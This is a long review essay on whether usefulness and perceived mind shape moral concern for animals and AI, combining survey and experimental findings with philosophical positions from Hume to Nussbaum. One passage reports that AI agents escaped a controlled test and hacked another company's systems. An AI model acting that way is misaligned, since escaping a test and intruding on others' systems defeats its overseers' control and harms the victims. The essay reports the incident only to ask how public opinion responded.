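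Wieringa and colleagues also found an effect in the opposite direction. In the second experiment, harm raised George's overall mind rating by 0.20 points through perceived pain but lowered it by 0.21 points directly, leaving almost no change. They suggest that participants may have denied George a mind to justify the harm, much as meat eaters do with farm animals. This is doubtful, because the participants gained nothing from the stabbing and so had nothing to justify. The result could also arise if the story made participants slightly more willing to say that George felt pain but didn't affect their other opinions of the robot. People who see more pain in a robot also tend to see more mind in it, so the analysis would show a positive effect of harm through pain and a negative direct effect that cancels it out.

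### Chatbots as tools and as companions

All the robots in these experiments appeared only in written descriptions or photographs. Since then, hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots, which can be both tools and companions. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way chatbots are introduced changes which mental capacities people think they have. In November 2024, they showed Americans without expertise in AI a short video that presented the language models behind chatbots as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group watched no video. The 470 participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much the models had each of 40 mental capacities.

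People who watched the companion video rated the models an average of 2.15 for emotional capacities, such as having feelings, compared with 1.62 in the other groups. For cognitive capacities, such as remembering things, the averages were 5.00 and 4.47. The tool video explained which tasks the models are good for, so its message was almost entirely about usefulness. It didn't raise perceived mind, but its viewers trusted the models' answers more than viewers of the companion video did (4.77 against 4.31). The companion video's effect on perceived mind appeared again in August 2025 with 604 new participants.

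This extends Wang and Krumhuber's finding to systems that people use. The 2018 companion robot seemed more emotional but no cleverer, while the companion video raised ratings of both emotion and intelligence. This may be because the video described the models as having agency and intentions. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues removed the five capacities that the video had mentioned, but a viewer who has just heard that a chatbot has intentions may well conclude that it has beliefs and wishes too. A cleaner test would use a video that presented chatbots as good company without describing their minds. Chen and colleagues didn't ask whether anyone could wrong a chatbot.

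*Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 101 frequent users of ChatGPT, most of whom treated it as an assistant, and 101 frequent users of Replika, a companion chatbot, most of whom treated it as a friend. Replika users rated their chatbot much higher for sentience (by about 1.1 standard deviations) and mind (1.2), and were more willing to grant it rights (0.8). The two groups trusted their chatbot's competence almost equally, for instance in its advice about work. So Replika's higher standing doesn't seem to come from its users thinking it is more capable.

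These people chose their own chatbots, however. Replika's users were also more inclined to see minds in robots generally and to believe that artificial beings contain a spirit. They may have chosen a companion chatbot because they already thought machines could feel. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) tested this direction of influence by describing an AI companion as having a mind or as mindless before participants talked to it for 15 minutes. It concludes that seeing a mind in an AI influences how companionable the AI seems. If using a companion chatbot also leads people to see a mind in it, the two effects could reinforce each other, and the effect of a small difference in how a company advertises its chatbot might grow over months of use.

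Users can be strongly attached to a chatbot without granting it moral standing. In 30 interviews, Manoli and colleagues found users who were deeply attached to their chatbots but denied that the chatbots had real sentience or rights. They also recount that when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that the company temporarily brought it back. Some may have thought that OpenAI had wronged the model, while others had lost something they relied on and wanted it back.

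### Welcoming a machine and owing it something

When people say they approve of an AI system because it is useful, they usually mean it is all right to use it, which leaves open whether it is all right to mistreat it. Hospital staff may be pleased with a robot that delivers medicines and still feel free to scrap it when a faster one becomes available.

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, studied both questions with 589 Americans. Participants rated how acceptable 100 actions were on a scale from 1 to 7. Forty were personal uses of AI, 40 were uses by organizations and 20 were ways of treating an AI, such as thanking it or deleting it. Participants also ticked whether each action was risky, dishonest or unnatural, whether it reduced accountability and whether it benefited anyone.

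Perceived benefit strongly predicted how acceptable people found personal uses. When 25 percentage points more people saw a benefit in a use, its acceptability was about 0.68 points higher, holding the other four factors constant. For ways of treating an AI, the same difference in benefit was associated with an increase of only 0.07 points, which could easily be chance. People found apologizing to an AI fairly acceptable (5.25), and more acceptable than treating an AI of human-like intelligence as property to buy, sell or discard at will (3.65), although only 27 per cent saw any benefit in apologizing and 52 per cent saw a benefit in treating the AI as property.

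This contrast is suggestive, but 20 actions are too few for a precise estimate. Benefit was also not statistically significant for organizations' uses of AI, so personal uses may be the exception. And participants judged whether an action would benefit someone, not whether the AI itself is useful. A researcher could study that by asking people about shutting down a chatbot that wants to go on existing, and telling half of them that thousands of patients rely on it. Participants would also have to say whether shutting it down wrongs the chatbot or only the patients, because the patients' needs would be a reason to keep it running.

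Even without such a test, the ratings show that some pleas from AIs count for little. Participants found it acceptable for an organization to shut down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue (5.24), and slightly less acceptable to delete a personal companion that says it has feelings and asks not to be "killed" (4.75). They found it far less acceptable to be constantly rude to a voice assistant (2.82). Presumably many were judging the user's manners, since it is hard to see how an insult could wrong a machine more than deletion does.

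People may even prefer robots whose jobs don't suggest that they have feelings. In *Clinical employment and nursing students' attitudes towards a humanoid social robot*, students agreed more strongly that a care robot should be "a useful device" for an older person than that it should be a companion. They also rated practical functions, such as medication reminders, above social ones. As future nurses, they may find it easier to work with a robot that nobody needs to feel sorry for.

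## Where does the public now place AI systems?

Most Americans regard present AI systems as tools and oppose giving them legal rights. But fewer than half say that no present system can feel anything, and many would protect a system that could. Survey results therefore depend heavily on whether people are asked about the chatbots they use or about an imagined future system with feelings.

### Do people think present systems can feel?

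The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is the longest-running source on this question. The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies the moral circle, began it in late 2021 with 1,232 US adults (Sentience Institute, 2022). *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the wave from November and December 2024, with 1,099 adults weighted to match the census. Seventeen per cent said that sentient robots or AIs already exist, 45 per cent said they don't, and 38 per cent were not sure. Only 25 per cent thought sentient AI was impossible.

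Lucius Caviola and Ali Ladak got more sceptical answers when they asked 1,202 Americans whether future AI could ever become conscious. Caviola reports in *Why AI consciousness could become the next great societal divide* (Down To Earth) that 45 per cent said it was impossible, 23 per cent said it was possible and the rest were unsure. The word "conscious" may explain part of the gap. A robot with cameras is "sentient" in the loose sense that it senses things, but nobody would call it conscious for that reason.

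Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, avoided both words. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. They told respondents that a system has subjective experience if it perceives or feels things, such as sounds, pleasure or pain, from its own point of view. The table gives the median estimates of the chance that an AI system with subjective experience will exist by each date.

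| Date | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| 2100 | 60% | 70% |

These opinions are not very firm. Respondents who were asked about the year 2100 put the chance at only 60 per cent, but when others were asked for the year by which it would reach 90 per cent, the public's median answer was 2075. The question that asked for a year did not let people answer "never", which probably made the dates earlier.

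Dreksler and colleagues also asked how confident people would need to be that an AI had subjective experience before they gave it at least some moral consideration. The median was 67 per cent for the public and 65 per cent for the researchers. Both figures are far above the chance either group gave to any 2024 system having subjective experience, so by their own standard most respondents owed those systems no moral consideration. But the typical respondent would give an AI some consideration without proof that it could feel.

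### Cruelty, protections and rights

People's opposition to cruelty toward a machine is weak evidence that they grant it moral standing. In a study by Wieringa and colleagues, participants condemned a man for stabbing a robot, though most of them denied that the robot felt pain.

Support for protecting AI systems is better evidence, at least when the protection is for the AI's sake. Dreksler and colleagues asked people to suppose they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience. More agreed than disagreed that others should respect such a system, the law should protect it, and people should care for it as they would for a pet. But support for protecting it was much lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and close to support for protecting businesses. Both the public and the AI researchers surveyed were split on whether to protect such a system's welfare for its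 own sake, which is the question closest to moral standing.

Even confidence that an AI had feelings did not bring it level with animals. Respondents may have supposed that the AI had feelings without really believing it. Or they may favour living things over machines, just as Caviola and colleagues found that people favour humans over equally intelligent chimpanzees.

Support was lowest for legal and political rights, which included voting, citizenship, free expression and "computing rights" such as maintenance and access to energy. Forty-nine per cent of the public and 35 per cent of the researchers agreed with computing rights. However, large majorities of both groups thought that an AI with subjective experience should behave honestly and answer for its actions, so they were more willing to treat it as a moral agent than as a moral patient.

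Polls differ widely on how many people support legal rights for AI. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites AIMS data in which 38 per cent of US adults supported legal rights for sentient AI. In a survey of 2,585 people from 1 to 4 June 2026, described in The Center Square's *Poll*, only 11 per cent of registered voters said that advanced AI should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, while 77 per cent said that AI should always be a tool under human control and 12 per cent were not sure. Support was 11 per cent among both Democrats and Republicans, but higher among voters under 30 (21 per cent) and Black voters (24 per cent).

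The AIMS figure of 38 per cent and the June figure of 11 per cent come from different questions, so they don't necessarily show that support for AI rights has collapsed. The AIMS question concerned an AI assumed to be sentient, while the June question didn't mention sentience and offered only two positions and a "not sure". Someone who thinks it would be wrong to torment a sentient AI, but would never let one own property or sue, would probably choose "tool". The poll would then count them with people who think no machine could ever be wronged. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a survey of 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public, has a similar problem. It asked whether an AI system will ever need "protections similar to human-rights", but someone could want some protections for AI and not those.

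Many people would rather nobody built a sentient AI. In the 2024 AIMS wave, 66 per cent supported a ban on developing one, up from 62 per cent in 2023 and 58 per cent in 2021. Dreksler and colleagues found less support, with 31 per cent of the public for a government ban and 41 per cent against. AIMS leaves out people with no opinion, but even among those who took a side in the Dreksler survey, about 43 per cent (31 out of 72) supported a ban. The milder statement that developers should never choose to build such systems had 41 per cent for and 31 per cent against, or 57 per cent support among those who took a side. Some people seem to want developers to refrain without wanting the government to force them.

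People may support a ban because sentient machines could suffer in large numbers or because they think such machines would be dangerous, so support for a ban is weak evidence of how they see AI's moral standing. In the 2024 survey of the public and AI researchers, 59 per cent of the public thought that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14 per cent disagreed.

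### Has concern for AI grown?

Two series of surveys appear to give conflicting results on how public attitudes toward AI changed between 2021 and 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that moral concern for AI welfare rose in the AIMS survey. But a study by Jason Jones and Steven Skiena, described in TBR News Media's *What does the American public really think of AI?*, found that Americans became more opposed to giving a human-level AI the same rights as a human being.

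Both could be right, because someone can become more worried about machines suffering and also more determined that they should never have equal rights. But Jones and Skiena changed how they recruited people between surveys, from Google Surveys, which Google had since closed, to Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research.

In late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis gave the AIMS survey to 1,510 people from Prolific as well as to their national sample. The Prolific group showed less moral concern for AI than the national sample, and only 11 per cent of them thought sentient AI already existed. Differences in age, politics, income and experience with AI explained almost none of the gap in moral concern. So at least part of the hardening that Jones and Skiena found may come from the people they recruited the second time.

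### An AI that feels and an AI that runs itself

Surveys can't show which property of an AI makes people care about it. Pauketat also led the four preregistered experiments in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, which varied autonomy and sentience, two properties that stories about AI usually combine. The 2,702 American participants, all recruited through Prolific, read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and looks up information.

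Some participants read that Corion was autonomous. It could turn itself on, and when a cool breeze came through the room, it stopped its calculations to read about wind. Others read that Corion stayed off until somebody needed it. To vary sentience, the researchers described Corion as either taking intense pleasure in the breeze or feeling nothing. The first experiment varied only autonomy, the second varied only sentience, and the third and fourth varied both, which made four versions of Corion. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped.

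After rating Corion's mind, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements about AI in general. One set included "I believe that considerations of fairness apply to robots/AIs too", which is the first of Opotow's three marks of inclusion. A second set was about how people treat AI, and included "Physically damaging robots/AIs without their consent is wrong". A third was about the harm that AI might do to people.

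The table gives the effects in standard deviations. The figures for the third and fourth experiments are approximate calculations from the published test statistics.

| Judgment | Autonomy, exp. 1 | Autonomy, exp. 3 | Autonomy, exp. 4 | Sentience, exp. 2 | Sentience, exp. 3 | Sentience, exp. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corion has a mind | 1.47 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 2.14 | 2.49 | 1.97 |
| People should treat AI well | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
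| Fairness applies to AI | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| AI may harm people | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.32 | none detected | none detected |

The paper concludes that sentience raised moral consideration more than autonomy did. This holds for the last two experiments, where the two moral measures rose by an average of about 0.30 standard deviations for sentience and 0.20 for autonomy. In the first two experiments autonomy had the larger effect, though on different groups of people. The paper's overall averages, 0.90 for sentience and 0.70 for autonomy, overstate the difference for moral judgments because they also include judgments of Corion's mind, where both effects were very large. A text that greatly changed how people saw Corion's feelings moved their view of whether fairness applies to AI by about 0.4 points on the 7-point scale. But the moral questions were about AI in general,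 and the effect might have been larger if the researchers had asked what people owed Corion.

Readers told that Corion had one property, sentience or autonomy, also tended to infer the other. In the second experiment, readers of the sentient version rated Corion 1.64 standard deviations more autonomous, although the text didn't mention autonomy. This may explain why sentience made AI seem more harmful in that experiment but had no detectable effect once the text also specified whether Corion could act by itself. Autonomy raised perceived harm all three times it was tested, though by less each time, and never detectably changed support for banning advanced AI.

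In the last two experiments, moral consideration was lowest when Corion neither felt nor acted by itself. Either property alone raised it, and having both did not add much.

Recruiting through Prolific probably made the average level of moral concern too low, but this should affect all versions of Corion alike.

### Useful to me, bad for everyone

Opotow placed benefit and harm at opposite ends of one scale, which worked for a beetle that either saved crops or ate them. Public opinion of AI doesn't fit on that scale. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57 per cent of Americans said that AI is bad for society and 50 per cent said that it is good for them personally, so at least 7 per cent said both (*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, The Pulse of NH). Seventy-three per cent saw a high risk that AI will hack secure computer systems,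 and 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction.

AI is also part of ordinary life, which laboratory robots never were. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 36 per cent say they interact with AI at least several times a day. People were worried about AI before most of this use began. In the first AIMS wave, a year before ChatGPT's release, 69 per cent of adults thought that AI might harm people in the United States, and 51 per cent thought it might harm them personally.

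So a typical American may use a chatbot to write her letters, believe that systems like it endanger the country, and have no settled view on whether it can feel. Few animals have ever been viewed this way. People are fairly sure that pigs, for example, can suffer and pose no economic threat.

### What the animal findings predict

| Finding from earlier research | Prediction for AI | Tests on AI so far |
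|---|---|---|
| Useful beings receive more concern | An AI that does more good for people gains standing | Partial: experiments on robots' jobs |
| Conflict narrows the scope of justice | Concern falls when protecting an AI would cost people something they want | Apparently none |
| Dangerous beings lose standing | An AI that seems harmful loses standing | Indirect, with mixed results |
| People deny the minds of beings they benefit from harming | Users lower their estimate of an AI's mind when its use seems to harm it | Apparently no direct test |

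The experiments on robots' jobs suggest that a job raises a robot's standing mainly when it seems to require feelings. Dreksler and colleagues found that most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books, while there was no such task that most researchers thought required it. People who hold the public's view and then meet a chatbot that does a therapist's work can conclude either that it feels something or that it isn't really doing therapy. Only the first conclusion would raise the chatbot's standing, and nobody seems to have checked which is more common.

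Conflict over land lowered students' concern for Opotow's beetle. With AI, the contested resource could be electricity. About two-thirds of respondents to the ABC poll opposed building new data centres, and people in a town worried about its power supply would presumably find it harder to accept that AI has a right to energy. A researcher could describe an AI that probably has feelings and depends on staying switched on, running on spare capacity in one version and on power that a hospital is short of in the other. People will naturally give the AI less power in the second version, so it would be more useful to measure whether they also become less inclined to say that fairness applies to it.

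The evidence on how danger affects moral standing is mixed. Piazza and colleagues found that a harmful disposition lowers an animal's standing, and Ladak and colleagues found that people care more about AIs that cooperate. But in Pauketat's experiments, autonomy made AI seem more harmful and also slightly more deserving of fairness. Likewise, the national AIMS sample perceived more threat from AI than the Prolific sample did, and showed more moral concern for it. Autonomy may raise concern by suggesting a mind and lower it by suggesting danger, with the first effect a little stronger. Viciousness doesn't raise concern for a dog in this way, because a gentle dog obviously has a mind too. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to describe two equally autonomous AIs, one well-meaning and one not.

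The theory of motivated denial is the hardest to apply to AI. The students who were about to eat roast beef already believed that cows can suffer, and that belief made them uncomfortable. Someone who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that any AI feels anything has little to be uncomfortable about and little room to lower her estimate. She might instead refuse to raise it. If convincing evidence of AI feelings appeared, people who rely on chatbots at work might accept it more slowly than people who don't.

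Caviola expects businesses and governments to face such pressure, because protecting AI welfare could limit how they train and use AI, at a cost to consumers and investors. This is conjecture, and for now AIMS respondents with more exposure to AI show somewhat more moral concern for it, which we would not expect if using AI led people to deny its mind. But the exposure measure covers films and news stories as well as products, and people who already care about AI may seek these out.

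A study modelled on the roast beef experiment would be fairly easy to run. All participants would read that a chatbot may find a certain kind of repetitive work distressing. Half would then expect to give the chatbot two hours of that work, and half would expect to do it themselves. If only the first group came to see the chatbot as having less of a mind, motivated denial would apply to machines as well.

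### Did the incidents of 2026 change anything?

Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* mentions the incident while reporting a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In the poll, 39 per cent said AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 36 per cent in August. The three-point difference is within sampling error if the August sample was about as large, and even a real change could be due to other news about AI.

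Many Americans were uneasy about AI before the incidents. In a survey of 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April, YouGov (2026) found that 54 per cent felt cautious about advances in AI and 47 per cent felt concerned. By early October, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep it under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The two polls used different questions, so their figures can't show a change, and neither included a question about whether people owe AI anything.

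No published poll seems to have measured public views of AI's moral standing both before and after the incidents. The Center Square asked about rights in early June and apparently has not repeated the question. The Sentience Institute ran another AIMS wave in 2025, which could serve as a baseline, but it does not appear to have published the results.

Earlier research supports conflicting predictions about what a repeat survey would find. If danger lowers moral standing, news of AI agents breaking into a company's computers should have made people less willing to apply fairness to AI. If signs of autonomy raise it, the same news could have made them slightly more willing, because an agent that escapes from a test looks very much as if it has goals of its own. Repeating the AIMS questions on moral concern would test this better than repeating the June question, particularly if the survey also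 asked people whether they had heard about the incidents. Support for rights in the June question is at 11 per cent, which leaves little room for a fall, and voters may choose "tool" because they want AI under control, whatever they think it can feel.

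## Should usefulness decide who is owed justice?

Experiments can show that people do less for useless animals, but not whether this is wrong. Some philosophers think justice is an arrangement among beings that can help or harm one another, in which case usefulness would properly help decide who is owed it. Others think a being has a claim on us because of what it can feel or the kind of life it leads, regardless of its value to anyone else.

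### Hume's powerless creatures

David Hume argued in 1751 that people owe one another justice only because it is useful. By justice he mainly meant respect for property and promises. If food and shelter were as plentiful as air, nobody would bother to claim them as property. After a shipwreck, survivors may grab whatever keeps them afloat without asking who owns it.

Hume then imagined a rational species living among us that was too weak to resist us or ever make us feel its resentment. He thought we would have a duty of humanity to treat these creatures gently, but we would not owe them justice, and they could keep their possessions only as long as we let them. He added that this is plainly our situation with animals.

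Creatures that can't stop us from taking what we want might still be very useful to us, for example by digging our gardens, but they can't give us a self-interested reason to hold back. *Hume on Resentment* points out that they can obey, give up possessions and resent their position, yet they neither take part in the conventions that create rights nor benefit from them. Like guests, they depend on their host's kindness and lack a tenant's right to stay when the landlord wants him gone.

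On this account, a being's rights depend on its strength. Hume wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians "tempted us to imagine" that we stood in the same position towards them, and so to abandon justice and even humanity. He seems to have thought this a mistake, but by his own reasoning it must have been a mistake about how unequal the two sides were. If the Europeans had been strong enough, his argument would imply that the Indians had a claim only to gentle treatment.

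### Gauthier's bargain

David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Moore explains in *Gauthier Contractarian Morality* that he starts from rational people who each want as much as possible for themselves. His theory is a form of contractarianism. According to Eggers in *Applied Ethics*, contractarians think a moral rule is justified if self-interested people would agree to it because they stand to gain more with it than without it.

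For example, Iris and Paul have neighbouring farms, and each can harvest 5 tonnes of wheat alone. If they share machinery and neither steals, each can harvest 8. Either could get even more by stealing unnoticed. Gauthier argues that it is still rational to become someone who keeps rules like the one against stealing, because people can often tell who will keep them and refuse to deal with anyone who won't.

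Sam lives nearby and is too ill to farm. Guaranteeing him a share would leave Iris and Paul with 7.5 tonnes each instead of 8, and they would get nothing in return. If they are purely self-interested, they have no reason to include him. Gauthier accepted this consequence. He wrote that animals, and people born with severe disabilities, fall outside a morality that depends on mutual benefit.

Being useful is not enough for inclusion, either. Iris's cow gives her a lot of milk, but Iris gets the milk whether or not she promises the cow anything. A being gains a place in the agreement only if others do better by cooperating with it than by taking what it has. Opotow's pollinating beetle therefore has no better claim to a place than her crop pest, since neither can make or keep a bargain.

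The best argument for Gauthier's approach is that it gives a selfish person a reason to behave well. Hearing that hens suffer may not move a man who cares about nobody, but he will listen if his neighbours threaten to stop trading with him. But Gauthier can't explain what such a man does wrong when he robs Sam and nobody else minds.

Sam may still get some protection through other people. If Paul is Sam's brother, he can refuse to share his machinery unless Iris agrees to leave Sam alone. Cohen (2016) argues in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* that contractarianism can give many animals enough moral standing to require what we ordinarily call decent treatment, and that both critics and Gauthier have made the theory seem less inclusive than it is. In earlier work, he suggested that people who care about animals can make protecting them a term of the agreement. This helps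 dogs more than beetles, because the animal still needs someone who cares about it and has something to bargain with.

### Rational agents and cruel characters

The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *The Animals Issue*, also denies animals moral standing, but his reason is that they lack rational agency, not that they have too little to offer. He grants that most animals can suffer. He defines rational agency as the ability to govern one's conduct by general rules and to consider what would happen if everyone adopted them. He thinks moral rules are those that rational agents would agree to under fair conditions. In John Rawls's version, the agents choose without knowing who they will be, and in T. M. Scanlon's they look for rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Either way, every rational agent counts, including any on Mars, so Hume's powerless creatures would count too.

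Babies are not rational agents, so Carruthers needs another reason to include them. He argues that people love their children and aged parents about as deeply as they love anything, and would fight a society that left them unprotected. Rational agents want rules that keep the peace, so they would give every human moral standing. He thinks attachment to pets does not justify the same protection, because it is weaker and may not exist in every culture. Critics can reply that the argument makes a baby's standing depend on how adults feel. Carruthers insists that babies end up with the same basic protection as anyone else, whatever the reason for granting it.

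*Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of Carruthers's earlier book (1992), considers how animals might be protected indirectly. Property law stops me from killing your dog, but it doesn't stop you from doing so. If many people hate to see animals suffer, their feelings may restrict what owners do, much as public affection for an old building can stop its owner from knocking it down. But this covers only suffering that others can't avoid noticing. One could tell people upset by factory farms that they needn't think about them.

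Carruthers tests this approach with Astrid, an astronaut who has left Earth for good and uses her cat as a dartboard. Nobody will ever find out, yet most of us think what she does is wrong. Carruthers argues that it is wrong because it shows she is cruel, and cruelty is a vice because cruel people are likely to hurt other people. On his account, a kind person should still help an animal for the animal's sake, but the reason for wanting people to be kind is how their kindness affects humans.

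Carruthers accepts that the link between cruelty to animals and cruelty to people may exist only in some cultures. He says that someone who slowly strangles a dog to improve the taste of its meat may not be displaying cruelty in a culture where people keep no pets. That is hard to accept, because the dog suffers just as much there as anywhere else.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* groups Carruthers with Immanuel Kant, who also thought that our duties concerning animals are really duties to people. Kant told his students that a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work does not wrong the dog, but damages the humanity in himself that he owes to others. Kant thought a dog that has served faithfully deserves to live out its old age in its master's care. So he treated usefulness as a reason for something like gratitude. Presumably, only the general rule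 against cruelty would protect a dog that had never worked.

### Suffering, rights and relationships

Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. He pointed out that a grown horse is more rational than a newborn baby. Peter Singer developed this into the principle that equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them. If a pig and a person would suffer equally, he thinks their suffering matters equally. He doesn't think we should treat them identically, since a pig has no interest in voting.

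Usefulness can still affect what a follower of Singer should do. If a firefighter can save only one of two equally frightened dogs, and one is trained to find people under rubble, she should save that one because of the people it will find, even though the other dog's fear matters just as much. The same reasoning can count against a useful animal, such as a laboratory mouse, when the benefits of an experiment to others outweigh the harm to the mouse.

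Tom Regan objected that Singer's utilitarianism treats individuals as containers for pleasure and pain, so that one may be harmed whenever this produces a better total. *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) uses the term "subject-of-a-life" for a being with desires, memories, some sense of its future and a life that can go well or badly for it. Regan argued that all such beings have equal inherent value, however useful or useless they are to others, and that nobody may sacrifice them merely to benefit others. His theory therefore protects a pig more firmly than Singer's does, even if the pig is useless to others. It offers a beetle very little protection, because Regan was confident only that mammals over about a year old qualify.

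Martha Nussbaum challenges the basis of mutual advantage in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), arguing that social contract theorists confuse who makes the rules with whom the rules are for. Iris and Paul may be the only ones who can negotiate, but it doesn't follow that they should negotiate only for themselves. A trustee, for example, makes decisions for a child who could never have hired her. Nussbaum thinks that animals, too, have a claim of justice to live the kind of life that suits their species. *Why Not Noah's Ark?* is harsher, and discusses theories of mutual advantage against the background of a long history of excuses for cruelty to people and animals.

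Carruthers rejects appointing trustees for animals when people draw up the moral rules. He argues that nobody would appoint them without already believing that animals deserve protection, which is the question the agreement is supposed to settle. This is a fair objection to deriving animals' standing from a contract. It does not apply to Nussbaum, because she thinks that people bring sympathy and a sense of justice to politics from the start.

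Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel question whether moral consideration should depend on having a qualifying property. They apply their views mainly to robots, where nobody can check directly for feelings. In practice, they argue, people first find themselves treating something as a companion or a tool, and only later describe the properties that supposedly justify this. They would therefore base moral consideration on relationships, which lets people discuss how to treat a robot without first settling whether it is conscious.

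If moral standing comes from relationships, as Coeckelbergh and Gunkel argue, a care robot could gain standing that an identical machine in a warehouse lacks, because many relationships begin with use. Slaveholders also had relationships with the people they enslaved. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel can reply that some relationships are better than others and that we should improve the bad ones. But anyone explaining why slavery was a bad relationship would naturally mention what it did to the enslaved people, and that seems to rely on their capacity to suffer.

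### Should we distrust judgments that benefit us?

None of these philosophers relies on surveys, but psychological findings might still weaken some moral beliefs. A debunking argument tries to discredit a belief by showing that it has a cause unrelated to its truth. Applied to usefulness, the argument goes like this:

1. People feel that useless beings matter less because those beings do not benefit them.
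2. Whether a being benefits people is irrelevant to its moral standing.
3. If a feeling comes from something irrelevant to moral standing, it is no evidence about moral standing.
4. So the feeling that useless beings matter less is no evidence that they do.

Even if the argument works, it doesn't prove that useless beings matter as much as useful ones. A bribed juror may vote to acquit an innocent man. The bribe only means that her vote isn't evidence of whether he did it.

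The evidence for the first premise is incomplete, because usefulness clearly affects how much people protect a being, but its effect on moral standing is less certain. Kahane and Caviola have the same difficulty with a debunking argument about the priority people give to humans. In its strongest form, the argument traces this priority to bare species membership, group self-interest, a taste for dominance and discomfort about eating meat. They consider that claim premature and too strong, because many things shape people's moral intuitions and some may be relevant. They conclude only that the gap in standing between humans and animals would be considerably smaller without the biases, though they can't say how small.

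They do offer some evidence of bias. In a study of 257 people, favouring humans because of their species correlated with racist attitudes (0.32) and sexist ones (0.41). They also cite a 2019 study by François Jaquet, in which meat eaters endorsed speciesism more strongly after reading ethical arguments for vegetarianism than after reading health-based ones. The meat eaters were probably reacting to criticism of their diet rather than to evidence.

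A contractarian such as Gauthier would reject the second premise, and no experiment can settle the disagreement. He thinks the ability to benefit others is what entitles someone to justice, so a critic who calls that ability irrelevant has assumed what she needs to prove.

Still, Gauthier could not use the second premise's failure to defend everything people do. In Opotow's 1993 study, students applied fairness more readily to a beetle that pollinated crops, although people can benefit from pollination without the beetle's agreement. On Gauthier's view, they were wrong to apply fairness to the beetle. The Danish students who were stricter with a man unwilling to work were closer to his view, since a man's willingness to work is some guide to whether he will keep his side of a bargain.

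Carruthers is more vulnerable to the argument at one point. Regan had asked why people who choose rules without knowing their sex or race should know their species. Carruthers answers that Rawls's veil of ignorance hides only what people widely agree is irrelevant, and that most people think species is relevant. If they think so because it suits humans, their agreement is weak support for his answer. But he also argues that some people would veto rules protecting animals because of the burden, and that argument doesn't depend on anyone's intuitions about species.

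The finding that people see less mind in an animal they are about to eat is more damaging, because it doesn't depend on a disputed moral premise. Expecting to eat beef is not evidence about what cows feel. Singer and Gauthier could agree that the students who lowered their estimates of the cow's mind were reasoning badly, although only Singer would think the mistake affected what the students owed the cow.

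Intuitions based on perceived mind are therefore open to doubt as well. People seem to see more feeling in a robot that keeps them company, or one they have imagined repairing, but neither companionship nor imagined repair shows that the robot feels anything. With animals, we can look for better evidence of feeling, such as whether an injured hen prefers food containing a painkiller. There is no similar way to check whether usefulness matters morally.

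It is harder to say whether the debunking argument also threatens the belief that suffering matters. Evolution probably favoured parents who responded to their children's distress, so this belief may have a useful origin too. If a useful origin discredited a moral belief, most moral beliefs would be discredited. A follower of Bentham could answer that she knows from feeling pain that it is bad, and has no reason to think it bad only when it is hers. A sceptic would say her experience shows only that her pain is bad for her.

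People do not apply the standard of suffering consistently, either. In another version of Kahane and Caviola's vaccine dilemma, 203 people thought it more wrong to sacrifice patients who had permanently lost the ability to feel anything than puppies highly sensitive to pleasure and pain (average ratings of 3.10 and 3.80, where 7 is absolutely right). The averages don't show whether this is a bias towards humans, as Singer could argue, or evidence that more than suffering matters, perhaps because the patients had families and once had wishes of their own.

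### A species that is no use to anyone

Imagine that 5,000 blind salamanders live in a flooded cave under a limestone quarry. They can feel pain, but nobody eats them, studies them or finds them beautiful, and no other species depends on them. The quarry company wants to drain the cave, and the salamanders would then dry out and die over several days. The company could move them to a similar cave for $50,000, or $10 each.

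| View | What the company owes the salamanders |
|---|---|
| Hume | Gentle treatment, but not justice |
| Gauthier | Nothing, unless someone bargains for them |
| Kant, Carruthers | Nothing directly, though its managers must not be cruel |
| Bentham, Singer | The same weight for their suffering as for any equal suffering |
| Regan | Respect for their lives, if they are subjects-of-a-life |
| Nussbaum | A chance to live as salamanders do |
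| Coeckelbergh, Gunkel | Unclear while nobody has any relationship with them |

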